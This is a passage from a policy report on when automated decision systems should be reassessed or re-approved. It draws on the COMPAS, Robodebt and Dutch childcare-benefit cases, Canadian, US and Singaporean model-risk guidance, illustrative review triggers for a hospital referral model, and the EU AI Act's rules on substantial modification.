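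One of the warnings was already partly out of date. Judges had to be told that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, but since January 2016 the department had compared newly assessed adults with other Wisconsin offenders. The rest of that warning still applied, because changing the comparison group alters who counts as high-risk but doesn't test whether those people reoffend more often.

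The trial judge said in his defence that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. The court also reasoned that judges need more information because they often have to rely on intuition without it. The vendor's account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, stresses that Wisconsin may continue to use COMPAS in sentencing. A student thesis by Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, found that sentence lengths in Wisconsin may not follow the risk levels, which would be consistent with judges giving the scores limited weight. But a weak pattern across many cases doesn't rule out a large effect in a few, such as Zilly's.

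### Robodebt: a year's worth of reviews every week

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It applied fixed rules written by officials rather than learning from data, so it is a useful case for studying the effects of wider use and less checking when the software doesn't change.

Since 2004, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that people reported while on benefits with employers' reports to the tax office. The comparison found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and officers investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. In 2015, the department proposed an online system that could cover all the mismatches. The Ombudsman's office, which handles complaints against the government, later reconstructed the rollout in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017).

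| Period | How the department handled mismatches | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Officers investigated the riskiest | About 20,000 a year |
| From July 2015 | Officers applied the new method by hand | 100,000 in this phase |
| From July 2016 | Online system, limited release | 1,000 |
| From September 2016 | Online system, full release | 783,000 expected in 2016–17 |

The expected total was 39 times the old annual figure. By Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notifications a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

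The department also stopped doing much of the checking. Officers had previously used legal powers to obtain records from employers. Under the new system, people had to prove their own earnings, sometimes from six years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. If someone didn't reply or left gaps, the system used an average for the missing earnings.

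Averaging fails when income is uneven. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. If the tax record shows her as employed all year, averaging spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights. She then appears to have had $500 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits, or $6,500 in total.

Something similar happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She had left a job in November 2010 and told the benefits agency, but her tax record covered the whole financial year. The system calculated a debt of $5,874.53, which officials eventually reduced to zero. Glenn chose such cases from complaints, so they don't show how common large errors were. Averaging could also understate debts, and the department had not modelled how often it erred in either direction.

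The department argued in its defence that about 20 per cent of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing after giving an explanation, about the same share as under manual reviews. Glenn agreed that critics were wrong to call this an error rate. But even if the share stayed at 20 per cent, the number of people having to clear themselves would rise from about 4,000 a year to about 157,000. The figure also does not show what people who never replied owed, because the system calculated their debts from averages. Glenn noted that the earlier cases had been riskier and that everyone who responded had spoken to an officer, so good results from the manual phase were weak evidence for the automated one.

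The scheme's approval was flawed. In 2014, the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal. Ministers or officials in either department could have insisted on settling the legal question before the first automated letter went out.

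Another chance came in January 2017, when the department paused the system after public criticism and the Ombudsman's office investigated. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. He recommended a comprehensive evaluation before any expansion, and said any expansion should be gradual. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during that investigation. The scheme resumed and, according to Services Australia, the agency now responsible, continued under successive names.

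In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up (2019) found "significant progress" on Glenn's recommendations. These concerned usability, transparency and fairness, so the government could make progress on all of them while continuing to average people's incomes unlawfully.

The practice ended under legal pressure. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law, and in November ministers announced that they would stop raising debts on averages alone. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* instead attributes the end to a Federal Court ruling late that year. In 2020, the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts based even partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The New Daily (2023)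 reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each.

Scott Morrison, who authorised the proposal's development as social services minister, called the Royal Commission's findings against him wrong and unsubstantiated. Stuart Robert, a minister when the scheme ended, said he had worked to get the legal advice and close the scheme. RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* includes both statements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct. It judged their conduct under anti-corruption law and did not assess whether the scheme had been sound.

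### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax administration used a model to score applications by how likely they were to contain inaccuracies. Officials then checked selected applications by hand. POLITICO reporter Heikkila writes that in 2019 it emerged that the model was self-learning, meaning it could adjust its scoring as it received new data.

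The rules such a model applies can change without anyone proposing an update, and they can become distorted if the model learns from checks that it selected itself. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 10 per cent of each group's applications contain errors. If officials check half of one group's applications and a tenth of the other's, they will find about 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct would rate the first group as five times as risky and send more of its applications for checking. The Dutch findings don't establish whether this happened, or how much of the harm came from learning after launch.

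The Dutch tax administration's benefits office drew nationality data from the population register to do its work, and it also used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an input to its risk score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory* concludes that the office's handling of nationality data broke the law for many years. The administration should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held such data on about 1.4 million people.

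The 2014 deadline was an obvious time to reassess every use of nationality data, including in the model. The tax administration could have done so itself, or its minister could have ordered it, but the model remained in use until July 2020, the month the authority delivered its report. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) records that the government accepted the findings. The authority imposed fines of €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

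Heikkila describes tens of thousands of victims of the wider benefits scandal, including a mother who received a bill for more than €100,000. The model was only one part of that scandal, so these figures don't measure the harm the model did.

After the model was withdrawn, it remained unsettled how the tax administration should oversee its other algorithms. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that an investigation by the authority criticised about half of them for lacking proper justification. The tax administration replied that calling them illegal was an exaggeration, because the authority had only questioned whether they complied with the law. In February 2026, the authority was still responding to the administration's plan for testing its selection tools, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens'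 *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) shows.

### Comparing the routes

| | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Robodebt | Dutch benefit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Its purpose | The number of cases and the amount of checking | Potentially its scoring, as it learned; its legal basis for holding some data |
| A chance to reassess | 2012, when judges began receiving scores | 2015, before Cabinet approval | January 2014, when data had to be deleted |
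| Who could have ordered it | The corrections department | Ministers or either department | The tax administration or its minister |
| What stopped it | Nothing; the court set limits | Legal advice and court action | Withdrawal in the month the regulator reported |

Monitoring accuracy alone would probably not have exposed the main problem in any of the three cases. A score can predict reoffending as well in a courtroom as in a treatment plan and still be a poor basis for punishment. Robodebt applied its rules correctly, but the rules were unlawful. A model that used nationality could have been good at predicting which applications were inaccurate and still have discriminated.

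Some of these changes are also easier for an organisation to notice than others. Wisconsin could have found the new use by listing everyone who received the scores, and the Australian department knew its own case numbers. To detect a change in a learning model, someone has to run the same set of past applications through it at different times and compare the scores, because scores on new applications may differ for other reasons.

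A reassessment in 2017 did not stop Robodebt. The investigation took place while the system was paused, but it focused on how people experienced the system, and officials withheld information about whether income averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to Australian Associated Press' *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. Such a body would be less dependent on the department whose savings are at stake, but it would still need access to the department's legal advice.

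Like other case reports, these three can't show how often growth in use causes harm, because systems that expanded safely are rarely investigated. A jail in New Mexico, for example, had COMPAS tested again after its population and detention policies changed. The resulting study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), checked how well the scores predicted misconduct inside the jail. None of the three cases involved generative AI, which may spread to new uses faster than a risk score because it can take on many tasks.

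Inquiries also judge with hindsight, as Glenn acknowledged about his own criticism of Robodebt's planning, and hindsight can make warnings look more obvious than they were. But the most important warnings in these cases date from before the outcome. The Australian legal advice was written in 2014, the Dutch deadline fell in the same year, and the report given to Loomis's judge included a warning against using COMPAS to set sentences.

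## What should set off a reassessment

In Wisconsin, Australia and the Netherlands, officials had reasons to reassess their systems well before a court or regulator stepped in. Triggers set in advance oblige officials to reassess when such reasons arise. Since September 2025, financial supervisors in Canada, the United States and Singapore have issued new guidance on when institutions should reassess their systems. The guidance does not apply to hospitals, but a hospital could borrow from it.

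### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example at the hospital | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Twelve months have passed since the last reassessment | Harm builds up for months before the date |
| Performance breach | An audit finds more errors than the agreed limit | The right answers arrive late, or nobody collects them |
| Change in data or system | The supplier releases a new version, or family doctors adopt a new letter template | Nobody tells the hospital |
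| Change in purpose | Managers start using the labels to plan staffing | Nobody thinks of it as a new use |
| Growth in exposure or reliance | The number of letters doubles, or doctors read a smaller share | Each month's change looks small |
| Incident or unusual overrides | A patient comes to harm after the model marks an urgent letter as routine | Staff don't report it, or don't connect it with the model |
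| Change in law or professional rules | A new guideline makes a routine symptom urgent | Nobody asks whether it affects the model |

Only the date works when nobody is measuring or reporting anything. A change in law or clinical guidelines has a different advantage, which is that the hospital can often read the new rule before it takes effect and act before the model makes a single extra mistake. (Companies that build the most advanced AI models also use triggers based on what a new model can do.)

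### Canada: a risk rating that sets the pace of review

OSFI's Guideline E-23 lists five events that should prompt a review: the development of a new model, a modification, a performance breach, a significant change in data and a scheduled date. Modifications include changes to the model or its supporting components, and data changes include new sources and altered definitions.

A new purpose, growth and greater reliance are missing from that list. They affect reviews indirectly, through each model's risk rating. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly reviewers examine the model, how closely staff monitor it, how senior its approver must be, and how soon the institution must reconsider the rating itself. OSFI expects institutions to update ratings regularly and after a trigger event, such as a fall in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure.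 Growth is not among OSFI's examples, so unless an institution adds it, growth may affect the rating only at the next regular update.

Suppose the referral hospital adopts this approach. At launch, it gives the model a low rating because it handles only 200 letters a week, and plans a full review every three years and a new rating every year. If volume grows at a steady percentage rate to 4,000 letters a week after two years, it will be about 900 a week after one year. A higher rating at that point could bring the full review forward by two years. If nobody updates the rating and volume stays at 4,000 a week in the third year, the model will have sorted about 340,000 letters before its first review.

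The rating is supposed to reflect a model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls reduce it, but it is unclear whether human checking counts as a control. If a hospital treats doctors' reading of letters as a control, the rating would stay the same when they read fewer. The rating would rise if the hospital instead treated the reading as a limit on the model's autonomy, which is one of the factors in the rating. The second approach is safer, because under the first the hospital could come to rely on the model much more without any change to the review schedule.

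Monitoring can trigger a review more directly. OSFI expects institutions to track changes in how people use a model, in its input data, in outside dependencies such as software versions, and in whatever the model describes, and to set thresholds for what counts as a breach. An institution that thought to do so could set a limit on the number of cases and review the model when that limit is breached.

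Monitoring includes checking that the model is still being used within its original scope. Accuracy figures can't show this, so someone has to compare the model's actual uses with its approved ones. The inventory that OSFI expects institutions to keep would help, because it records each model's approved uses, limitations and dependencies, and the dates of its last and next reviews.

Some models learn continually, so they have no separate updates to review. Respondents to the consultation on E-23 asked how they could get approval for changes to a model that is always changing. OSFI replied that each institution should set its own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. For example, an institution could run the same 1,000 old letters through the model every month and count how many labels differ.

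The hospital has to compare the model with the version it last approved, not with last month's version. If 1 per cent of labels change each month, a 3 per cent limit on monthly change will never trigger a review, although up to 12 per cent of labels could differ from the approved version after a year. This test can show only that the hospital is no longer using the model it approved, not whether the new labels are better or worse.

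A change elsewhere in an institution's systems may also merit a new approval, according to OSFI, even if nobody has altered the model.

### United States: guidance without an enforceable standard

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

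SR 26-2 addresses growth more directly than E-23 does. It defines a model's exposure as how much the model's output matters to a bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Exposure and purpose together determine whether the model is material. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep track of it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material.

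This approach suits systems that start small, as the hospital's did. But the regulators don't specify the conditions, so each bank has to define "material" as something staff can notice. At the hospital, it could mean 1,000 letters a week, or the first week in which some letters go unread.

The Federal Reserve and its partners also warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if misapplied. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, they recommend considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. They also want banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. If three of the hospital's models process letters written on the same template, a new template is a reason to reassess all three.

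A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow SR 26-2, but regulators may still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or in unsafe or unsound practices. A bank with weak triggers for reassessment might therefore face no consequences until a supervisor finds such a violation or practice.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their own risk management to decide how to control them. In Canada, OSFI applies the same principles whatever technique a model uses, though an institution may decide that a particular use of generative AI carries little risk.

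SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It might therefore not cover a scheme like Robodebt, even if a bank ran it. Canada's definition of a model might cover it, because the definition includes applications of judgmental assumptions, and Robodebt assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight.

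| Trigger | Canada (E-23) | United States (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Scheduled reviews, at intervals that depend on the risk rating | Periodic review, at intervals each bank chooses |
| Performance breach | Prompts a review | Prompts a bank to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model |
| Change in data or system | Prompts a review | Affects how often a bank validates the model |
| Change in purpose | Prompts a new rating; staff also check the original scope | Calls for considering further analysis and reviewing controls |
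| Growth in exposure or reliance | Counts towards the rating | May turn an immaterial model into a material one |
| Incident or unusual overrides | Material errors prompt a review | No specific trigger |
| Change in law | Regulatory risk counts towards the rating | No specific trigger |

### Singapore: rating reliance directly

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed in a November 2025 draft that financial institutions treat their reliance on AI as a separate factor when rating the risk of each use. According to *From principles to practice*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' account of the draft, they would also rate each use by its impact and complexity. Reliance would depend on how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee the process it supports.

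Under this scheme, the hospital doctors' decision to read fewer letters would raise the rating, so nobody would need to decide whether their reading counts as a control. But MAS's description of reliance leaves out how hard it would be to work without the system. Doctors might read every letter and still depend on the model because the hospital no longer has the staff to sort letters by hand.

The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), a trade group with about 150 member firms, supported using impact and reliance as factors but objected to complexity. It argued that a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complex internal tool may carry little risk. It also thought that classing every AI agent as complex would make the complexity factor less useful.

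Robodebt supports the first argument, because its calculation was simple but the harm was large. However, faults in a complex system can be harder to find, and the US regulators count complexity among the factors that increase inherent risk. ASIFMA would accept complexity as a secondary factor. Its members have an interest in the outcome, because a high rating means more work for them.

A second objection concerned suppliers, which ASIFMA said change their AI products frequently and without notice, making it hard for institutions to assess each change. It wanted MAS to limit the notification requirement to companies that provide general-purpose AI under a direct contract. That would spare institutions many notices about minor features. But if the hospital's supplier built its product on another company's language model, a change to that model could alter how the product sorts letters without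 anyone having to tell the hospital. In Canada, OSFI expects a review of a supplier's model to include any other models that feed into it.

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects institutions to make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of suppliers' AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, reports that the guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents, unlike the US guidance. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

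MAS gave the industry longer to comply than the 12 months it had proposed. ASIFMA had asked it to consider a longer or phased transition. The expectations on oversight and risk management systems now apply from October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability from October 2028. In the draft, the life-cycle controls included monitoring. An institution could therefore know for a year that it relies heavily on a system before MAS expects it to have full monitoring in place.

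### Fixed dates or events

The main argument for fixed dates is that an event triggers a review only if someone thought of it in advance and is watching for it. Fixed dates also make people ask broad questions, such as whether the system should exist. Performance monitoring rarely raises these questions, and accuracy was not the main problem in any of the three public-sector cases.

Reviewing models on fixed dates can take a lot of staff time, however. Respondents told OSFI that some institutions have hundreds of models and that validating all of them would be onerous. OSFI declined to set a single frequency and let it depend on the risk rating. Suppose a bank has 300 models, each review takes one person three weeks, and a reviewer works 45 weeks a year. Reviewing every model annually would take 20 full-time reviewers. Reviewing the 30 riskiest every year and the rest every three years would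 take eight. This saving depends on accurate ratings, because a model with an outdated low rating would be reviewed less often than it should be.

Scheduled reassessments can also come too late. If the hospital's letters grew at a steady percentage rate from 200 to 4,000 a week over two years, annual reviews would happen at about 900 letters a week and again at 4,000. A rule requiring a reassessment whenever volume doubles would lead to reassessments after about 5½, 11, 17 and 22 months. The first would happen at 400 letters a week, when doctors could still read them all in about 13 hours.

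The starting point for measuring growth matters as much as the limit. In this example, volume grows by about 13 per cent a month, so a rule that required reassessment only when monthly growth exceeded 20 per cent would never apply, even though volume rises twentyfold. The hospital needs to compare current volume with volume at the last full reassessment.

ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that independent reviewers could rely on the results of routine performance management, so that periodic revalidation might be unnecessary. This is reasonable where outcomes arrive quickly and staff measure everything that matters. It would be risky at the hospital, where routine figures could miss errors in letters that nobody reads and might not show whether managers have found a new use for the labels.

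Scheduled reviews and reviews prompted by events work best together. Events can bring a review forward, while the schedule sets the longest permitted gap between reviews. A review prompted by an event should postpone the next scheduled one only if it covered everything the scheduled one would have. Otherwise, a supplier that updates its software every few months could prompt a series of narrow reviews, each postponing the full review by another year.

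### Binding rules or discretion

Binding triggers are useful because the people who decide whether to reassess a system often benefit from keeping it running. The department that ran Robodebt was responsible for delivering savings from it, and a hospital that depends on its model has to find more doctors if a review goes badly. A binding rule also prevents a manager from postponing a review because the month is busy. The EU's AI Act creates some legal duties of this kind.

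The case for discretion is that no single threshold suits every organisation. The Federal Reserve and its partners point out that similar models can present different risks at different banks. A limit of 1,000 letters a week might be too strict for a large hospital and too loose for a clinic with one doctor. ASIFMA adds that detailed rules may soon be out of date because AI changes quickly.

But leaving everything to the institution creates uncertainty that the industry dislikes. ASIFMA asked MAS to explain what would count as being "materially dependent" on AI, but cautioned against definitions or thresholds that would restrict firms' judgement. It also asked what would require a firm to complete full validation after a pilot. That question matters for any system that starts small, because a pilot can grow into normal use without anyone deciding that the pilot has ended.

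Supervisors can reduce the conflict by requiring each organisation to write down its own triggers and then holding it to them. E-23 comes close to this, because institutions choose their own thresholds but should review any model that breaches them. But an organisation can choose thresholds that its system will never reach, so someone without a stake in the system needs to approve them and any later changes.

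Institutions asked OSFI for a grace period in which they could use a supplier's updated model before validating it, and OSFI did not grant one. They may still adopt an exceptions policy that allows limited, specific uses before validation is complete. Under such a policy, someone has to decide on the exception and its limits, whereas a general grace period would let every update through automatically.

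Guidance can influence institutions even if it isn't binding. Hogan Lovells considered MAS's proposals non-binding but expected supervisors to be more likely to examine AI governance during inspections. Nobody can yet compare the results of the three approaches, because E-23 and the Singapore guidelines have not taken effect and SR 26-2 is less than a year old.

### Triggers for the referral hospital

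The hospital could turn these ideas into a short list of triggers. The thresholds in the table at the end are illustrative, and another hospital would need to work out its own from its volume, staffing and error rates. They assume the hospital recently approved the model for 4,000 letters a week with an error rate of 2 per cent, and that half of the errors are urgent letters marked routine.

Each month, doctors check a random sample of 1,600 letters, which takes about 53 hours. At the present error rate, they should find about 32 errors. A limit of 48 errors gives about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year. If the error rate rises to 3 per cent, the audit has about an even chance of reaching the limit in any one month and about a nine in ten chance within three months. A limit of 42 would catch the rise sooner but would raise at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

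Urgent letters marked routine have their own limit, because a fall in routine letters marked urgent could hide a rise in these. The audit should find about 16 a month, and a limit of 28 has a similarly low chance of a false alarm. For the planted errors, the table uses an assumed normal catch rate of 90 per cent, or 54 out of 60. If doctors still catch errors at that rate, the chance of their catching fewer than 48 is under 1 per cent.

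What happens during a review is as important as the threshold. OSFI expects institutions to have contingency plans for when a model is unavailable, gets worse or fails. MAS's draft mentioned "kill switches", which turn a system off at once. ASIFMA asked when other measures would be enough, such as limiting the number of cases, sending them elsewhere or disabling one function. The hospital would often need these narrower measures, because reading all 4,000 letters takes 133 hours a week, while reading one type that makes up a tenth of them takes about 13.

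The people named below are responsible for noticing when a threshold has been crossed and starting the review. A committee that doesn't include the model's owner then decides whether the hospital may continue using it. The hospital also needs a rule for missed deadlines, or a review could drag on while the model runs as before. The hospital could keep the temporary restrictions in place until the committee decides, and suspend the model if the committee hasn't decided within another four weeks.

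| Measure | Illustrative threshold | Person responsible | Deadline for a decision | Action while the review runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last full reassessment | 12 months | Medical director | The anniversary | Continue, but add no new clinics |
| Errors in the monthly audit of 1,600 letters | 48 in total, or 28 urgent letters marked routine | Lead doctor for referrals | 2 weeks | Doctors read every letter of the worst-affected type |
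| Software version, and labels on 1,000 stored letters | Any new version, or 10 labels that differ from the approved version's | Head of IT | Before the switch, or 1 week after finding an unannounced one | Keep or restore the old version; if that is impossible, doctors read the affected types |
| People and departments using the labels, checked every three months | Any use outside the approved scope | Referrals manager | 4 weeks | Stop the new use |
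| Average letters a week, over four weeks | Twice the number at the last full reassessment | Referrals manager | 4 weeks | Staff sort any further increase by hand |
| Share of letters that doctors read | 10 percentage points below the share at the last full reassessment | Lead doctor for referrals | 4 weeks | Return to the earlier share |
| Planted errors caught over 12 weeks | Fewer than 48 of 60 | Patient safety officer | 4 weeks | A second doctor re-reads a sample of the letters |
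| Overrides over four weeks | Less than half or more than twice the usual rate | Patient safety officer | 2 weeks | Doctors establish the right answer for 200 accepted and 100 overruled letters |
| Serious harm after a wrong label | One case | Patient safety officer | 1 week | Doctors read every letter of that type, starting the same day |
| New law or clinical guideline | Any that affects how the hospital sorts letters or uses patients' data | Compliance officer | Before it takes effect | If the review is unfinished by then, doctors sort the affected letters by hand |

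## Which changes need a fresh approval

The referral hospital reviews every new version of the model, but for most updates the supplier doesn't have to repeat the legal assessment that let it sell the product. The EU's AI Act and the FDA's rules for medical devices both separate routine updates from changes that need a new assessment. Both also let suppliers describe some changes in advance and make them later without a fresh approval.

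### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, human oversight and risk management. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

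A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, which is broader than the definition's requirement that the change affect it.

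"Affect" need not mean "worsen", so a literal reading could cover almost any retraining. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a narrower test in older EU product law, under which a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or comments for the series that includes the paper, and such companies would benefit from a narrow definition. Daniel Schnurr, who wrote the paper, takes sole responsibility for its content.

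A new assessment may involve less work than the first, because EU guidance on product rules allows a company to reuse tests and documents for anything the change doesn't affect. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A "fresh approval" can therefore mean that the provider's own staff repeat a check, and no regulator or outside assessor looks at the change beforehand. Outside assessors check some biometric systems and many products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

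A provider can avoid later assessments by planning for changes in the first one. Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The hospital's supplier could, for example, plan to retrain its model every three months and keep the share of urgent letters the model misses below 2 per cent. A version that missed 3 per cent would fall outside that plan. Canada's OSFI instead lets each institution set its own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed.

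CERRE points out that this lets providers choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one leaves room for more changes later, but the provider needs evidence that the system works under all the conditions described. Where providers assess their own systems, nobody outside the company checks that evidence before launch.

### Who takes on the provider's duties

A company or hospital that makes a substantial modification to someone else's system becomes the provider of the modified version. If the hospital's data specialist retrained the model on local letters in a way the supplier had not planned, the hospital might have to carry out a conformity assessment, write the technical documentation and monitor the new version throughout its life, which few hospitals have the staff to do.

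The original supplier has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says the supplier must provide, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Authorities can fine a supplier that doesn't cooperate. The duty does not apply if the supplier had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

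According to CERRE, the Act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. The hospital's supplier could therefore include the model in its monitoring figures without knowing that it had been retrained.

The provider's monitoring plan has to deal with unintended changes, such as drift. The Commission was going to require a standard template for these plans. The 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt the plan to their organisation. That flexibility will make it harder to compare providers' plans.

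Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that from December 2027, certain deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Under Article 27 of the Act, these elements include how often the deployer will use the system and how people will oversee it. A benefits agency that sent many more cases through a model, or had officials check fewer of them, might therefore have to update its assessment even if the software stayed the same.

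### Why suppliers may leave old systems unchanged

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by their own safety laws. A system on the market by the relevant date stays outside the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly.

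The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, the exemption applies to the whole type and model, including units sold later. Suppose two suppliers offer almost identical medical products, one launched in July 2028 and the other in September 2028. In 2031, the first could still sell its unchanged product to new hospitals without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, while the second would have to meet them all.

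Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, so a new system like the Dutch benefit model could not rely on the exemption indefinitely.

It is less clear what would end the exemption for other systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the duties apply once a system is "substantially modified", but the amended article refers to "significant changes in their designs". Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two ideas as equivalent and mentions changes of purpose as well as design. But recitals only help to interpret a law, so a supplier could argue that an old system keeps its exemption if its purpose changes but its design doesn't.

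The exemption can discourage improvements that would otherwise be worth making. Suppose an update would cost €50,000 to build and bring in €100,000, while complying with the Act would cost €200,000. A supplier that had to comply anyway would gain €50,000 from the update, but one that had to comply only because of the update would lose €150,000. The second supplier might leave the system alone or make only small changes that it can call routine.

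A system can become less well calibrated even if nobody alters it, as the four systems that Kopanitsa studied did. The Act's monitoring duties also don't apply to exempt systems, so their suppliers might not have to look for such a decline. Other laws may still require monitoring; medical devices, for example, have their own rules on surveillance after sale.

EU legislators attributed the delay to missing standards and national authorities that were not yet ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply without knowing what regulators would accept. The original Act gave three reasons for the exemption itself: legal certainty, time to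 adapt and continuity for people already using these systems.

These are good reasons for a delay, but they don't fully justify an exemption with no end date. Once the standards exist, suppliers of old systems can use them too. The 2030 deadline for public authorities shows that legislators could have set a date for everyone. Security problems and customers' demands may force many suppliers to update anyway. A supplier that builds on another company's language model may also have to change its product when that company withdraws the model.

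### A hiring system and four ways to change it

The Commission has published little guidance on when an update stops being routine. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. In July 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss expected separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain by the end of September. Guidelines on substantial modification do not seem to have appeared by early December.

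CERRE gives the example of an invented retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, starts feeding it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the system's provider.

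It then describes four smaller changes, and doesn't settle whether any of them is substantial.

| Change | Who makes it | Reason to call it routine | Reason to call it substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants for every job in the company | Retailer | The software and data stay the same | The first assessment covered only entry-level shop jobs |
| Retrain on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | The data are of the same kind | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
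| Alter the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | The vendor's own settings allow it | The risks may change although the code has not |
| Replace the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | The first assessment may have planned for it | Accuracy changes significantly |

Whether the retailer needs a fresh approval to use the system for a wider range of jobs depends largely on how the vendor described its purpose. If the vendor wrote "ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs", using the system to choose accountants is outside the approved scope. If it wrote "ranking job applicants", that use is within the scope as written, but the system may never have been tested on accountants, so a regulator would have to look at the test data as well as the description.

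Retraining can make a system more accurate overall and still affect its compliance. Suppose the old version wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants in each of two equally large groups. After retraining, it rejects 6 per cent in one group and 13 per cent in the other. The average falls to 9.5 per cent, but good applicants in one group are now more than twice as likely to be rejected as those in the other. To plan for this kind of retraining, the vendor would need to set separate limits for each group.

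Treating new settings as routine is easiest to justify if the vendor tested the range its controls allow. If it tested only one cut-off but lets customers choose any, the first assessment is weak evidence of how the system will behave after the retailer changes the cut-off. The vendor could reduce this uncertainty by limiting the controls to settings it has tested.

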